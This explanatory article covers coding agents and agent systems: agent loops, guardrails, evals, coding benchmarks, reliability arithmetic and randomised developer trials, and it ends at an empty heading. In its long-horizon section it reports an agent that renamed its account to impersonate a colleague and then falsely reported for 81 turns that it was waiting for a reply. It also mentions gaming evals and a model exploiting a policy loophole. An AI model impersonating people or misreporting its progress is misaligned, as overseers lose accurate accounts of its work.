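# AI Coding Agents in Conventional Software and in the Building of Agents: What Can Be Delegated and What Still Needs Engineering

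## What coding agents do, and how an agent differs from an ordinary program

A coding agent is a program that writes and changes other programs. At its centre is a large language model, a system that has learned from a very large body of text and code to continue whatever text it receives. Ordinary code around the model lets it read, edit and run files repeatedly until it has finished a task. Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and Gemini CLI are well-known examples. By June 2026, AI-generated code was becoming the main way software goes into live use, according to Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) in *Introducing FrontierCode*. They work for Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin.

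The same models are also used in newer products. A company can build a customer-service agent that reads a complaint, looks up the order and decides on a refund, where an older system would have offered a fixed menu. A product like this, in which a model chooses the actions as it runs, is called an agent system. A coding agent may well build an agent system, so it helps to keep the two terms distinct.

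### The loop inside a coding agent

*What is agentic engineering?*, Willison's guide for working programmers, defines agents as things that "run tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A coding agent is then an agent with a tool that executes code.

Suppose an online bakery's checkout page accepts delivery dates that have already passed, and a developer describes the problem to a coding agent in one sentence. The harness, the ordinary code around the model, sends the model that sentence and a list of tools for searching the project, opening files, editing files and running commands. If the project has an instruction file, the harness sends that too. This is a text file of standing rules for coding agents, usually named something like AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, and a typical rule might be "run all the tests before you finish".

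The model's first reply is a request to search for every mention of delivery dates. The harness runs the search, adds the results to the text so far and sends everything back. In its next replies, the model requests a particular file, then proposes an edit, then requests a test run. Two tests fail. The harness sends the error messages back as more text, the model proposes another edit, and this time the tests pass. The loop stops when the model answers without requesting a tool. It can also stop on an error or at a maximum number of turns, according to OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*.

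Every action the model requests, including reading or changing a file, goes through ordinary code, which can refuse it. Running the code the model writes also provides a check that doesn't depend on the model's own opinion of its work, though it covers only what the tests cover. Willison treats execution as the defining capability for this reason, since code that nobody has run is of limited value.

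The model also retains nothing from the episode, so the next session starts from the same model with the same tendencies. Willison argues that the coding agent as a whole can still improve if people update its instructions and tools after a mistake. An after-the-fact fix is a rule, a branch in the code or a line in a prompt that someone adds to stop one observed failure from recurring.

In *State of Play*, a talk at the QCon London software conference, Böckeler (2026) traced the shift in coding tools from basic autocomplete to autonomous agents. Autocomplete proposes the next few lines as a developer types, and the developer accepts or rejects each proposal. An agent working beside a developer runs the whole loop, while the developer watches, answers questions and interrupts when it goes wrong. An agent working alone takes a description of the task and returns a completed change, so a person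 first sees the work when it is finished. Findings about one of these ways of working may not hold for another. For example, a trial of autocomplete is weak evidence about an agent that has run unsupervised for hours.

Using a coding agent is not the same as "vibe coding," a phrase the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined in February 2025 for prompting a model and forgetting that the code exists. Willison wants to reserve the phrase for unreviewed, prototype-quality code, whichever tool produced it.

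### One small change, from issue to release

The bakery's checkout is conventional software, meaning that its code determines its behaviour and anyone can check that behaviour against a stated specification. In a well-run project, the repair would go roughly as follows.

A clerk who has had to phone an annoyed customer files an issue, a written report in the project's list of faults and requests. Somebody then has to work out the requirements, meaning what the software should do. "No past dates" leaves open whose clock decides the date, and whether a customer can order at eleven at night for the next morning when the bakers start at four. The answers become the specification: reject any date earlier than the next baking day, by the bakery's clock. Somebody also has to consider the architecture, meaning how the parts of the system fit together. A check on the server would cover orders from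 both the web page and the phone app, while a check in the web page would miss those from the app.

The code itself may be four lines long. The developer also writes unit tests, short programs that each run one small piece of code on a fixed input and compare the result with the expected one. One test might check that the code rejects yesterday's date, and another that it accepts next Tuesday's. A good unit test gives the same result every time it runs on unchanged code.

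The developer then opens a pull request, which is a proposed change submitted for review before it becomes part of the project. A server runs all the project's tests. A reviewer notices that the new code duplicates an existing function for working out baking days, and that the form for weekly bread subscriptions has the same fault as the checkout. The developer revises the change, and a maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, merges it. (A project's merge rate is the share of pull requests it accepts.) The new version is then ready for release. A careful team sends it to a few customers first, watches for errors and keeps the old version ready.

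Very little of this work is typing code. Willison says that in software generally, the craft has always been figuring out what code to write. A coding agent can also attempt most of the other steps, such as drafting the specification, writing the tests and reviewing the pull request. But the time the bakers start work may not be in the project's files, in which case somebody has to supply it.

### The parts of an agent system

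The bakery might also build a customer-service agent to handle complaints, such as one from a customer who wants compensation because the cake for Saturday's birthday arrived on Monday. According to OpenAI, conventional software helps a user through a sequence of steps, whereas an agent performs the steps on the user's behalf. A simple chatbot is not an agent by this definition, because its model does not control what happens next. OpenAI also advises builders to check that a job involves judgement, unwieldy rules or a lot of free text before they build an agent for it, since a deterministic program may otherwise be enough.

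| Part | In the bakery's agent | Where its behaviour comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Interprets the complaint, picks the next step, words the reply | Training, and the text the model receives |
| Instructions | Refund policy, tone, when to fetch a person | The team writes them; the model may or may not follow them |
| Tools | Look up an order, pay a refund, send a message | Ordinary code, though the model chooses when to use each tool and with what values |
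| State | The conversation so far, the order, refunds already paid | Ordinary code and a database |
| Permissions | No refund above $30 without a clerk's approval | Ordinary code |
| The rest of the harness | Runs the loop, assembles the model's input, applies checks, keeps a log | Ordinary code |

Most of the rows are ordinary code, which a coding agent can write and test as usual. For example, a unit test can establish that the refund tool rejects a request for $31. But the model determines whether the agent will offer this customer a refund at all, and whether it will offer the same refund if she words her complaint differently. Builders can only sample that behaviour, because no unit test of the tool can establish it.

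For that they use evals, which are repeatable trials that run the whole agent system on a scenario and grade the outcome, usually over several runs. The bakery might have a simulated customer complain about a late cake twenty times and count how often the correct amount leaves the account. Whether seventeen out of twenty is good enough is a business decision. Some scenarios should be held-out cases, which the builder never sees during development. Without them, a team, or a coding agent working for it, can keep adjusting the system until it passes the known scenarios while learning little about how it will handle the next customer.

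A guardrail is a limit on what an agent can do or output. A written guardrail is an instruction to the model, such as "never refund more than $30", and it works only if the model complies. An enforced guardrail, such as the same limit coded into the refund tool, works outside the model and holds whatever the model produces. OpenAI's list of guardrails includes blocklists, limits on input length, filters for personal data, classifiers that flag unsafe or off-topic messages, and risk ratings for tools, which can be used to pause a dangerous action until a person approves it. The classifiers run outside the main model, but they are often models themselves and can misjudge a message, whereas the refund tool's limit is a simple numerical check that requires no such judgment.

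OpenAI recommends that teams start with guardrails for the risks they already know and add more as real failures turn up. The standard advice also includes handing over to a person when the agent keeps failing or when an action is hard to reverse.

A coding agent is also a model in a harness, with tools, state and permissions. But it produces code that people can read and test before anyone relies on it, whereas the bakery's agent may have paid the refund before anyone looks.

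### How capable coding agents are in December 2026

SWE-bench Verified was long the usual benchmark for coding agents. It consists of real issues from open-source projects, and a change counts as correct if it passes the project's tests. In February 2026 OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions, as the research institute Epoch AI recounts in *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026).

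METR, an independent evaluation group, found in *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) that maintainers would reject roughly half of the agent-written changes that passed the benchmark's tests. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human contributors, could not revise their work after criticism. METR therefore reads the result as a warning about benchmark scores and does not claim that it shows a fundamental limit on what agents can do.

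Newer benchmarks try to grade what a maintainer would look at. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes one in which an agent works alone on a single issue in a real project. The agent is graded on held-out tests and a maintainer's list of criteria, which covers style and the project's conventions as well as correct behaviour. The current version is Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026). More than 20 open-source developers built its tasks from projects they maintain, each spending over 40 hours per task. Many of the criteria concern things the prompt leaves out. For example, if the prompt names a bug in one place and the same bug exists in neighbouring code, the agent should find and fix both, as the bakery's reviewer expected with the subscription form.

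In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on this benchmark, against 42.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 41.1% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). The comparison is a little uneven because Carbon ran at medium reasoning effort and Fable at very high. The score is a weighted total over the criteria, and a solution that fails any blocking criterion gets zero, so 49.1% does not mean that maintainers would merge half of Fable's changes. More computing does not reliably produce a better change. At its highest setting, Fable cost an average of $44.70 per task and scored lower than at the setting below.

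Cognition also ran eight models on both versions of the benchmark. Their scores ranged from 43.9% to 54.6% on FrontierCode 1.1 and from 17.7% to 45.5% on 2.0. It is hard to tell how much of the drop comes from unstated requirements, because the new tasks are also bigger, with reference solutions that change 89% more lines on average.

Agents' results are more striking when the goal is explicit. For FrontierCS 2, researchers at Berkeley deleted the key code from 48 published computer science papers and gave agents five hours to write something better. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* that Claude Opus 5.5 beat the original code in 28 cases. Anthropic reports in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that the new models helped its engineers with software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible, though this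 is the company's account of its own models.

Newer models are not always better at programming. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked OpenAI's later GPT-6.2 Astra first overall on 206 professional tasks in eleven fields but judged it bad at software engineering. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on Epoch AI's own work and found that none met the institute's standard for an employee.

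Most of this fits Cognition's summary that models have become very good at following long, careful specifications but still struggle to infer what a user wants, respect unwritten constraints and foresee the later consequences of a change. Cognition sells a coding agent, so it has little reason to exaggerate those weaknesses, although it does have a benchmark to promote.

How much of the work from issue to release can a team delegate besides writing the code? Requirements, architecture, review and testing may still determine whether the software is any good, or some of them may have mattered mainly because code used to be slow and expensive to write. The bakery's refund agent raises a further question. A coding agent may be able to build it like any other program, the same way it repaired the checkout, or a product that takes part of its behaviour from a model may need a different kind of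 engineering, however well the builder writes code.

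## Why some behaviour can be specified and some can only be sampled

The fix to the bakery's checkout was a one-sentence rule: reject any date earlier than the next baking day. It covers every date anyone could enter, including dates nobody tested. Several people who build agents argue that nobody can write such a rule for much of what an agent does, and that the habits of conventional software engineering therefore mislead builders.

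Schmid (2025), in *Why (Senior) Engineers Struggle to Build AI Agents*, argues that engineering used to mean removing ambiguity, so that a known input and known code gave a known output. Schmid compares the traditional engineer to a traffic controller who owns the roads and the lights, and the agent builder to a dispatcher who gives a driver instructions but can't be sure which way the driver will go. Schmid thinks experienced engineers struggle because they distrust the model and try to "code away" its unpredictability with fixed routes and yes-or-no fields. If a user approves a research plan but wants it to focus on the US market, a field that records only approval or rejection loses the request about the US market. Schmid would keep the text, let the model choose the path, and measure how often the agent succeeds. On this view, an agent that succeeds in 45 of 50 runs can be ready for customers.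 Schmid also says that junior engineers often ship working agents faster than senior ones, but gives no data.

LangChain's *Agent Engineering* (2025) goes further and proposes a new discipline. It argues that conventional developers mostly know their inputs and can define their outputs, whereas users can type anything to an agent, so "every input is an edge case". It therefore recommends that teams test a reasonable amount, release early and learn from live use. LangChain gains if engineers believe that agents need new methods and tools, because it sells LangSmith, a product for recording and evaluating what agents do, which the article advertises at the end. Its argument therefore deserves scrutiny. "Every input is an edge case" is an exaggeration, since most people who want to cancel a subscription probably use the word "cancel", but it is difficult to handle the requests of those who don't.

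### A branch for every phrasing

Suppose the bakery has an agent for its weekly bread subscriptions, and a customer writes, "I won't be needing the loaf any more." The agent thanks her for getting in touch, and the loaf arrives on Friday as usual. She complains. A developer, or a coding agent, then adds a branch that runs before the model receives the message, and a unit test to go with it:

```
if "won't be needing" in message:
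    start_cancellation(customer)

def test_wont_be_needing():
    result = handle("I won't be needing the loaf any more")
    assert result == "cancellation started"
```

The branch starts a cancellation whenever a message contains the words "won't be needing". The test, which sends the customer's sentence through the code and checks that a cancellation begins, will pass every time.

The following week someone writes, "We move to Spain on the 3rd, so Friday's was our last. Thank you for everything!" The branch misses this, so the developer adds "our last". Then a customer writes that she won't be needing the seeded loaf this week, just the white one, and the branch cancels a subscription she wanted to keep. A branch for "cancel" would also end the subscription of someone who writes, "please don't cancel, I only want to skip Easter". Schmid describes a conversation in which a customer asks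 to cancel, then accepts an offer of half price. The keyword branch would have ended that subscription before anyone made the offer.

Rerunning the test would not expose the problem, because the developer wrote both the branch and the test on the assumption that certain words in a message settle what the customer wants. A passing test therefore doesn't show whether the branch will handle the next customer correctly. Having someone else write the test would help, though perhaps less than one might hope. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) concluded that, at the reliability life-critical systems need, experiments cannot justify the assumption that programs written separately to one specification fail independently. There is much less reason to assume independence between a branch and a test that one person wrote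 on the same afternoon.

The developer could keep adding phrases, and a long list does better than a short one. In *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication*, Furnas, Landauer and colleagues (1987) studied the words people spontaneously choose for things in five domains. Two people favoured the same term with a probability below 0.20. In simulations, a system that recognised only its designer's favourite word failed 80 to 90% of the time in many common situations, and allowing unlimited aliases improved performance several-fold. The study concerned single terms, and "cancel" is surely more standard than most, so the bakery's failure rate would be lower. But a longer list can't help the customer who wants to skip Easter, because each new phrase catches some real cancellations along with some messages that only resemble them.

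The delivery-date rule was also an after-the-fact fix, which someone added because one customer was annoyed. It generalises because a program can compute "earlier than the next baking day" from the date alone. "Wants to stop the subscription" depends on what the customer means, but the branch checks only a property of the text. A language model is also a program and usually interprets such messages correctly, but nobody wrote or can state the rule it uses to recognise a cancellation. Rules in program code apply without exception, which suits a refund limit but also means that a rule which picks out the wrong messages will do so every time.

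### Letting the model interpret and the code set limits

A better design uses the model for the parts that need interpretation and ordinary code for the parts that have exact answers. In the house-hunting agent that Jones (2026) describes in the talk *Build Systems, Not Code*, code calculates the commute, the agent judges which listings deserve a closer look, and a person approves each viewing before the agent books it.

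In the bakery's version, the model receives the whole conversation and fills in a short form. The action must be cancel, pause, change, question or unclear. Other fields hold the subscription, the starting date and any refund. For the family moving to Spain, the form might read "cancel, weekly seeded loaf, from the 3rd, refund $12". Jones treats this structured output as a contract between one step and the next, and adds that if nobody can specify its shape, the task may still be too vague.

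The model cannot cancel anything itself. Ordinary code receives the form, runs the checks below and makes the change only if they all pass.

| Check in ordinary code | An error it stops | An error it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| The subscription belongs to the logged-in customer | Cancelling a stranger's bread | Picking the wrong one of her two subscriptions |
| The refund is $30 or less, or a clerk has approved it | A refund of $300 | A refund of $12 for a loaf that did arrive |
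| The customer has answered yes to "Stop the weekly seeded loaf from the 3rd?" | Cancelling when she wanted to skip a week | Filing her cancellation as a question, so that nobody asks her |

Everything after the form is conventional software, so unit tests can cover it whatever the customer wrote. Jones also warns that a model may reword a request when it retries, which makes the repeated request look like a new one. The code that pays refunds therefore needs its own record of what it has already paid, and a unit test can cover that too.

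The bottom right-hand cell of the table is the original complaint. The redesign does not guarantee that the model will recognise a cancellation, but it makes the other mistakes less serious and narrows what the bakery has to measure to how often the model fills in the form correctly. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) sketches a similar eval for a refund agent. Code checks that the agent verified the customer's identity, that the refund was at most $100 and that it went through, while a second model judges whether the reply showed empathy.

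### Counting combinations

Suppose the code after the form depends on ten yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the customer has paid in advance or has already had a refund this month. These make 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations. A computer can quickly run a small test for each combination, though nobody would want to write a separate branch for each. Fewer tests will often do. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (2010), a guide from the US standards institute NIST, gives a set of 13 tests that includes every possible combination of any three of the ten conditions. The method relies on the observation that failures usually depend on only a few input values. In one NASA application, a single value was enough to trigger 67% of the failures, while 93% needed no more than two and 98% no more than three. Across all the domains that NIST studied, no failure needed more than six.

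So the number of combinations doesn't separate the agent from the checkout. But the method also needs a list of conditions and the right answer for each test. A thousand test inputs are of little help if nobody can determine what the program should do with them, which NIST calls the oracle problem. The bakery's refund policy supplies both the list and the answers for the code after the form, but the bakery has neither for the customer's message. No combinations of ten conditions, such as "mentions Spain" or "says thank you", cover what customers write. And the bakery has to decide the right response to a message like "I'm thinking of stopping" before anyone can test for it.

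### What repeated runs can establish

When builders have no list to work through, they take samples, and it is easy to misapply the arithmetic of sampling. If an agent gets each step of a 100-step job right 99% of the time and any error ruins the result, the whole job succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) note in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that the probability of success falls below a half by step 69. They treat the formula only as a baseline, because it assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never recovers from one.

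Recovering from errors can greatly improve an agent's chance of completing a long run. Wang and colleagues model a clean run as having a 3% chance of picking up an error at each step, and a run that contains an error as having a 5% chance per step of failing for good. An agent that never repairs its errors survives 100 steps about 10% of the time, while one with a 25% chance per step of repairing the damage survives about 60% of the time. The parameters are illustrative, but the difference comes entirely from repair, because the agent makes fresh mistakes at the same rate in both cases. This supports Schmid's advice to return an error message to the model as further input, where a conventional program might crash.

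Dependence between errors can also have the opposite effect. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha et al., 2025) found that earlier mistakes in the text a model receives make later ones more likely, an effect called self-conditioning. Wang and colleagues cite an older coding agent running on GPT-4, whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Hard tasks produce more failed edits, so difficulty may explain part of that gap. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports that a model with eight billion parameters later corrected only about 19% of its wrong steps, though this doesn't show how often the best models recover.

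Some failures hardly fit a per-step error rate. In one run that Wang and colleagues describe, an agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, concludes that independent compounding of errors is a useful null model but not a confirmed law, and that more plausibly runs either go fine or go badly wrong, for reasons researchers can't yet reliably predict.

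A similar calculation applies when an agent repeats a whole job. Schmid's 45 successes in 50 runs are a success rate of 90%. At that rate, the chance of succeeding eight times in a row is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. Anthropic distinguishes pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, from pass@k, the chance that at least one does. Pass@k suits a coding agent that can try several repairs and keep one that passes the tests. For the bakery's agent, pass^k is the better measure because customers need the agent to be right every time. In an earlier article, *Pass@k vs Pass^k* (2025), Schmid writes that a support agent that fails every third request isn't ready for use.

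The 43% figure is correct only if every run has the same 90% chance of success. Suppose instead that there are ten equally common kinds of request, and the agent always handles nine correctly and never handles the tenth, perhaps because that kind of customer never says "cancel". The average is still 90%, but a request picked at random and run eight times has a 90% chance of succeeding every time. A single average can't distinguish these two agents, though the second has a fault that the bakery can find and work on. The average is also uncertain, because with 45 successes in only 50 runs, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from about 78% to 97%.

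If the redesigned agent gets through 300 runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 1%. An agent that failed 1% of the time would still produce a clean record about 5% of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05. The bound is approximately three divided by the number of clean runs. A bakery that handles 2,000 requests a year could therefore see no failures in the eval and still face up to 20 in a year of use. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean runs.

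Even the 1% bound holds only if the runs are independent and resemble what customers send. If the bakery runs ten scenarios thirty times each, it learns a lot about those ten but little about others. The bound also stops applying when the bakery changes the model or its instructions, or begins to serve customers who write differently.

### Why programming is a favourable case

The same arithmetic applies to coding agents, yet they complete long tasks. Haldar argues in *Coding Agents Are Outliers* that the nature of software work makes this possible, and that we shouldn't expect the same in other fields. An agent gets quick feedback by running the code and its tests, and programmers have already built the debuggers and other tools it needs. The internet holds a vast amount of code, along with written accounts of how programmers test, review and release it. The people who build the models are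 programmers too, so they notice the models' faults in their own daily work. In most professions, Haldar says, the important knowledge is in experts' heads, and results arrive late. It may take months to learn whether a marketing campaign worked, and years to learn whether legal advice did.

*The verifiability gradient* quotes Karpathy's claim that conventional software easily automates what people can specify, while trained models easily automate what people can verify. A task is verifiable if a system can start it afresh, easily attempt it many times and get an automatic grade. The checkout repair meets all three conditions. For the subscription agent, a simulated customer makes fresh attempts easy, but the grade depends on knowing what the customer wanted, which the builder decides in advance when writing the simulated customer. The eval is therefore only as good as the builder's idea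 of how customers write, and it can repeat the false assumption behind the keyword test in a larger and more expensive form.

How easily work can be checked varies between parts of a job as well as between fields, so Haldar overstates the contrast when he says that code either works or it doesn't. The maintainers in METR's study would have rejected many changes that passed the tests. Plenty of work outside programming can be easy to check. For example, a database shows whether a refund was made, whatever the agent told the customer. Automatic graders can also be wrong about cases that look clear-cut. Anthropic describes a flight-booking test that its model Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" by finding a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the user a better solution.

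A team can hand the refund limit to the coding agent that builds the subscription agent, because it can run the tests and revise its code until they pass. It has no comparable way to check whether the finished product will understand customers unless somebody supplies one. A keyword branch replaces that vague requirement with one a unit test can confirm, but passing the test doesn't show that the product understands customers. Haldar thinks most fields now trying agents need better workflows, meaning fixed sequences of steps, some of which a model may help with. Schmid concedes that workflows are sometimes the better choice. The redesigned cancellation is close to a workflow, since it has one interpretive step followed by fixed code.

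### How much of the difference is new

An engineer might reply that software has always had to cope with unexpected input. *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* (Miller, Fredriksen and So, 1989) began after noise on a telephone line during a storm added stray characters to one researcher's commands and programs crashed. The researchers then fed random characters to 88 standard utilities, a method now known as fuzzing, and between a quarter and a third of those they tried on each version of the system crashed or hung.

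The objection is right about open-ended input. But Miller and colleagues counted only crashes and hangs as failures, so they did not need to know the correct output. A text editor's specification also covers random characters, since the editor only has to insert them. Unforeseen input makes behaviour hard to specify when the right response depends on what the input means.

Nondeterminism is an even weaker basis for the distinction, although Schmid and LangChain both rely on it. Conventional programs that share a network or run several tasks at once can also behave differently from one run to the next. Even if the bakery's model always gave the same answer to the same text, it could still misread a new phrasing, and the bakery would still have to sample phrasings to find out how often. Butler and Finelli made a similar point about conventional software: a program is either correct or incorrect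 with respect to its specification, but its failures occur at random because its inputs arrive at random.

Engineers were testing conventional software statistically long before anyone built an agent on a language model. Littlewood and Wright studied how many test cases, drawn to match real use, a safety-critical program should pass without failure after it has failed an earlier test and been repaired. The limits of such testing were also known by then. Butler and Finelli calculated that testing one copy of a system against a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions would take more than a million years.

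Conventional software does differ from an agent in what a developer can do after a failure. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli reanalysed, a program's probability of failure per input was 0.98 after the first repair and below 0.001 after the sixth. Each repair removed a fault, a specific place where the code departed from its specification. Repairing faults like these works well, at least until the remaining ones become too rare to find. When the bakery's model misreads a message, a developer can rewrite the instructions but can't point to a faulty line, and LangChain warns that small changes to a prompt can shift behaviour widely. Repairs to ordinary code can also break other things, which is why projects rerun all their tests, but the developer can read the code and work out what a change could affect.

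The strongest objection for everyday work is that an agent system consists largely of ordinary code. Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, analysed ten widely used open-source agents and found that, on average, only about 22% of the lines of code depended on the model's output. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (2026) reports that many agent failures begin as ordinary bugs, for example when code misreads the values that the model supplies for a tool. Conventional methods are the right ones for such faults.

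In the agents that Xiong and colleagues studied, existing tests ran on average less than half of the lines that depend on the model. Coverage ranged from 5% in one agent to 93% in another, so much of the shortfall must come from how much effort each team put into testing, rather than from the code being hard to test. Tests tended to cover decisions with a fixed format or a limited set of values, and to miss those that depend on open-ended values. The bakery's form permits only five actions, which moves decisions from the second group into the first.

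Older testing methods can also be partly applied to the model's part of the agent. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points to metamorphic testing, which checks how outputs relate to each other, so the tester doesn't need to know the correct output for each input. The bakery could word one cancellation in twenty ways and require the same form from the agent every time. This partly avoids the oracle problem, though an agent that misread all twenty in the same way would pass.

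Most of the difference is therefore one of degree. Unforeseen input, randomness, incomplete specifications and expensive testing all affect conventional software, but agents usually have more of each. The difference in kind is narrower than Schmid or LangChain suggests. When the right action depends on what someone means, no known rule settles in advance whether the system is correct, so success with one message makes success with the next more likely but doesn't guarantee it. Spam filters had this property long before agents did, but a filter only sorts mail, while an agent may pay out money. In the bakery's redesigned system, this part is only the filling in of one short form, though it is the part the customer wrote in about.

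## Controlled trials with developers: speed and understanding

If ordinary programming suits coding agents as well as Haldar argues, developers who use them should finish their work sooner. Comparing users with non-users can't test this reliably, because keen programmers may adopt new tools first, and people may save the tools for jobs that suit them. A randomised trial avoids both problems by leaving to chance who may use the tool, or on which tasks. Researchers have run such trials since the days of autocomplete, and the tools have changed so much that a trial's date matters nearly as much as its size.

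### Autocomplete at three companies

The best-known early trials tested GitHub Copilot in 2022 and 2023, when it was still an autocomplete tool. Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 electronics manufacturer each gave randomly chosen developers access before others. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analyses the records of 4,867 developers and estimates that using Copilot raised the number of pull requests they completed each week by 26%. The standard error is 10.3 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about 6% to 46%.

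The 26% applies to developers who took up the offer, and many didn't. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of those invited signed up in the first two weeks. Comparing everyone invited with everyone else would have diluted the effect, so Cui and colleagues used the random invitation as an instrument. This amounts to dividing the difference in output between the groups by the difference in the share who used Copilot. If invitations led 40% of a group to use the tool and raised the whole group's output by 10%, the estimated gain per user would be 25%. In that example, a manager who only offers the tool should expect a gain closer to 10%.

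| Company | Developers at the start | When access differed | Change in completed tasks | 95% interval | Weight in the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,746 | September 2022 to April 2023 | 27% more | 2% to 53% more | 64% |
| Accenture | 320 | July to December 2023 | 18% more | 19% fewer to 55% more | 30% |
| Manufacturer | 3,054 | Up to six weeks in autumn 2023 | 54% more | 30% fewer to 138% more | 6% |

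(The developers add up to more than 4,867 partly because Cui and colleagues excluded 225 people at Microsoft, most of whom were not software developers.)

The average gives more weight to more precise estimates, so the manufacturer contributes very little to it despite supplying most of the developers. Only Microsoft's estimate is statistically distinguishable from zero on its own. Microsoft owns GitHub and employed two of the study's authors. A second experiment at Accenture ended when layoffs hit 42% of the participants. Its estimate was a 39% fall in completed tasks, with a standard error of 37 percentage points, and including it would lower the average gain to 21%. Other field experiments have found no significant change in merged pull requests, according to *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026).

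Walsh reports in *How generative AI affects highly skilled workers* that the gain was 27% to 39% for newer and more junior staff and 8% to 13% for senior developers. It is less clear whether the extra pull requests were as good as the others. At Microsoft, reviewers approved a larger share of pull requests, while at Accenture the share of builds that succeeded fell by about 17%. Microsoft ended its trial early because developers in the comparison group had heard about AI coding tools and wanted Copilot too.

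### Experienced developers in early 2025

Laboratory experiments had produced bigger gains than these. In one from 2023, developers with Copilot finished a basic web server 56% faster. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) object that models have probably seen many such servers in training, and that most programming is very different from this exercise. They also distrust counts of pull requests, because a developer with an AI tool may split the same work into more pieces. In their own trial, run for METR, developers listed real issues from their projects, and a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each one. The researchers compared how long the issues took with and without AI.

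Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks, which averaged two hours each. They worked on large open-source projects, which averaged 1.1 million lines of code and to which they had typically contributed for five years. METR paid them $150 an hour. On tasks randomly assigned to allow AI, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a chat window and an agent, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

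Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The developers predicted beforehand that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Among outside experts, economists predicted a saving of 39% and machine-learning researchers predicted 38%.

Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. Developers expected too much of AI, which may have led them to use it where it didn't help. They also knew their projects so well that AI had little to add, and the slowdown was worse on the issues they knew best. The projects were large and complex, which developers thought made AI perform worse. AI was also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. Reviewing and cleaning up its output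 took 9% of their time. AI also lacked knowledge about the projects that the developers had never written down.

Inexperience with the tools is a less convincing explanation. Developers who had used Cursor before slowed down about as much as the others, and nobody clearly improved over their first 30 to 50 hours with it. Waiting for the model took only 4% of their time. But the trial was too small to test explanations like these properly, and the researchers call the evidence for all of them only suggestive.

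The trial is better evidence against a large saving in this setting than for a slowdown of exactly 19%, because it had only sixteen developers and its confidence interval nearly reaches zero. The developers' misjudgment of their own speed is harder to dismiss, since they believed they had saved a fifth of their time and would be badly wrong even if the true slowdown was only 2%. Becker and colleagues do not extend the result to all programming, and say it is consistent with large savings on small new projects or in unfamiliar code.

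### Handing the whole task to an agent

Economists were slow to study agents. In May 2026, *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) described the studies it reviewed as tests of autocomplete or chat. Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025) had already compared an agent with an older tool in a small experiment from the spring of 2025, reported in *Code with Me or for Me?* They recruited 20 students who regularly used GitHub Copilot and had never used a coding agent. Most had at least three years of professional programming experience.

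Each student spent 40 minutes with Copilot, which by then also had a chat window, and 40 minutes with OpenHands, an open-source agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both sessions involved the same type of task, such as fixing a bug in an established project or collecting and analysing data from the web. The researchers chose problems that existing agents had failed to solve alone. Three of the four researchers, including two from Carnegie Mellon University, worked for All Hands AI, the company behind OpenHands.

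Participants solved 25% of the tasks correctly with Copilot and 60% with the agent. This is a difference of 35 percentage points, not a 35% increase as the paper states. The standard errors of 10 and 11 points suggest about five correct solutions with Copilot and twelve with the agent. A rough 95% interval for the difference is 6 to 64 points.

For correct solutions, participants also spent less of their own time with the agent (12.5 minutes) than with Copilot (25.1 minutes). Including the time the agent spent working, the total was 27.9 minutes, so developers save time only if they do something else while it works. This comparison excludes everyone who failed, so it rests on a handful of successes that may have come from different people and easier tasks. Just over half of the participants said they understood Copilot's output better than the agent's.

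Chen and colleagues ran their trial in the same months as METR, with some of the same models, yet AI looks far more useful in it. The results are compatible because METR compared AI with no AI, whereas Chen and colleagues compared two AI tools. METR's developers also knew their projects intimately, while the students worked in unfamiliar code. One student added a feature to matplotlib, a large library for drawing charts, without knowing how its code was organised, which is help that a developer with 1,500 commits to a project doesn't need.

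### METR's second trial and the tasks developers withheld

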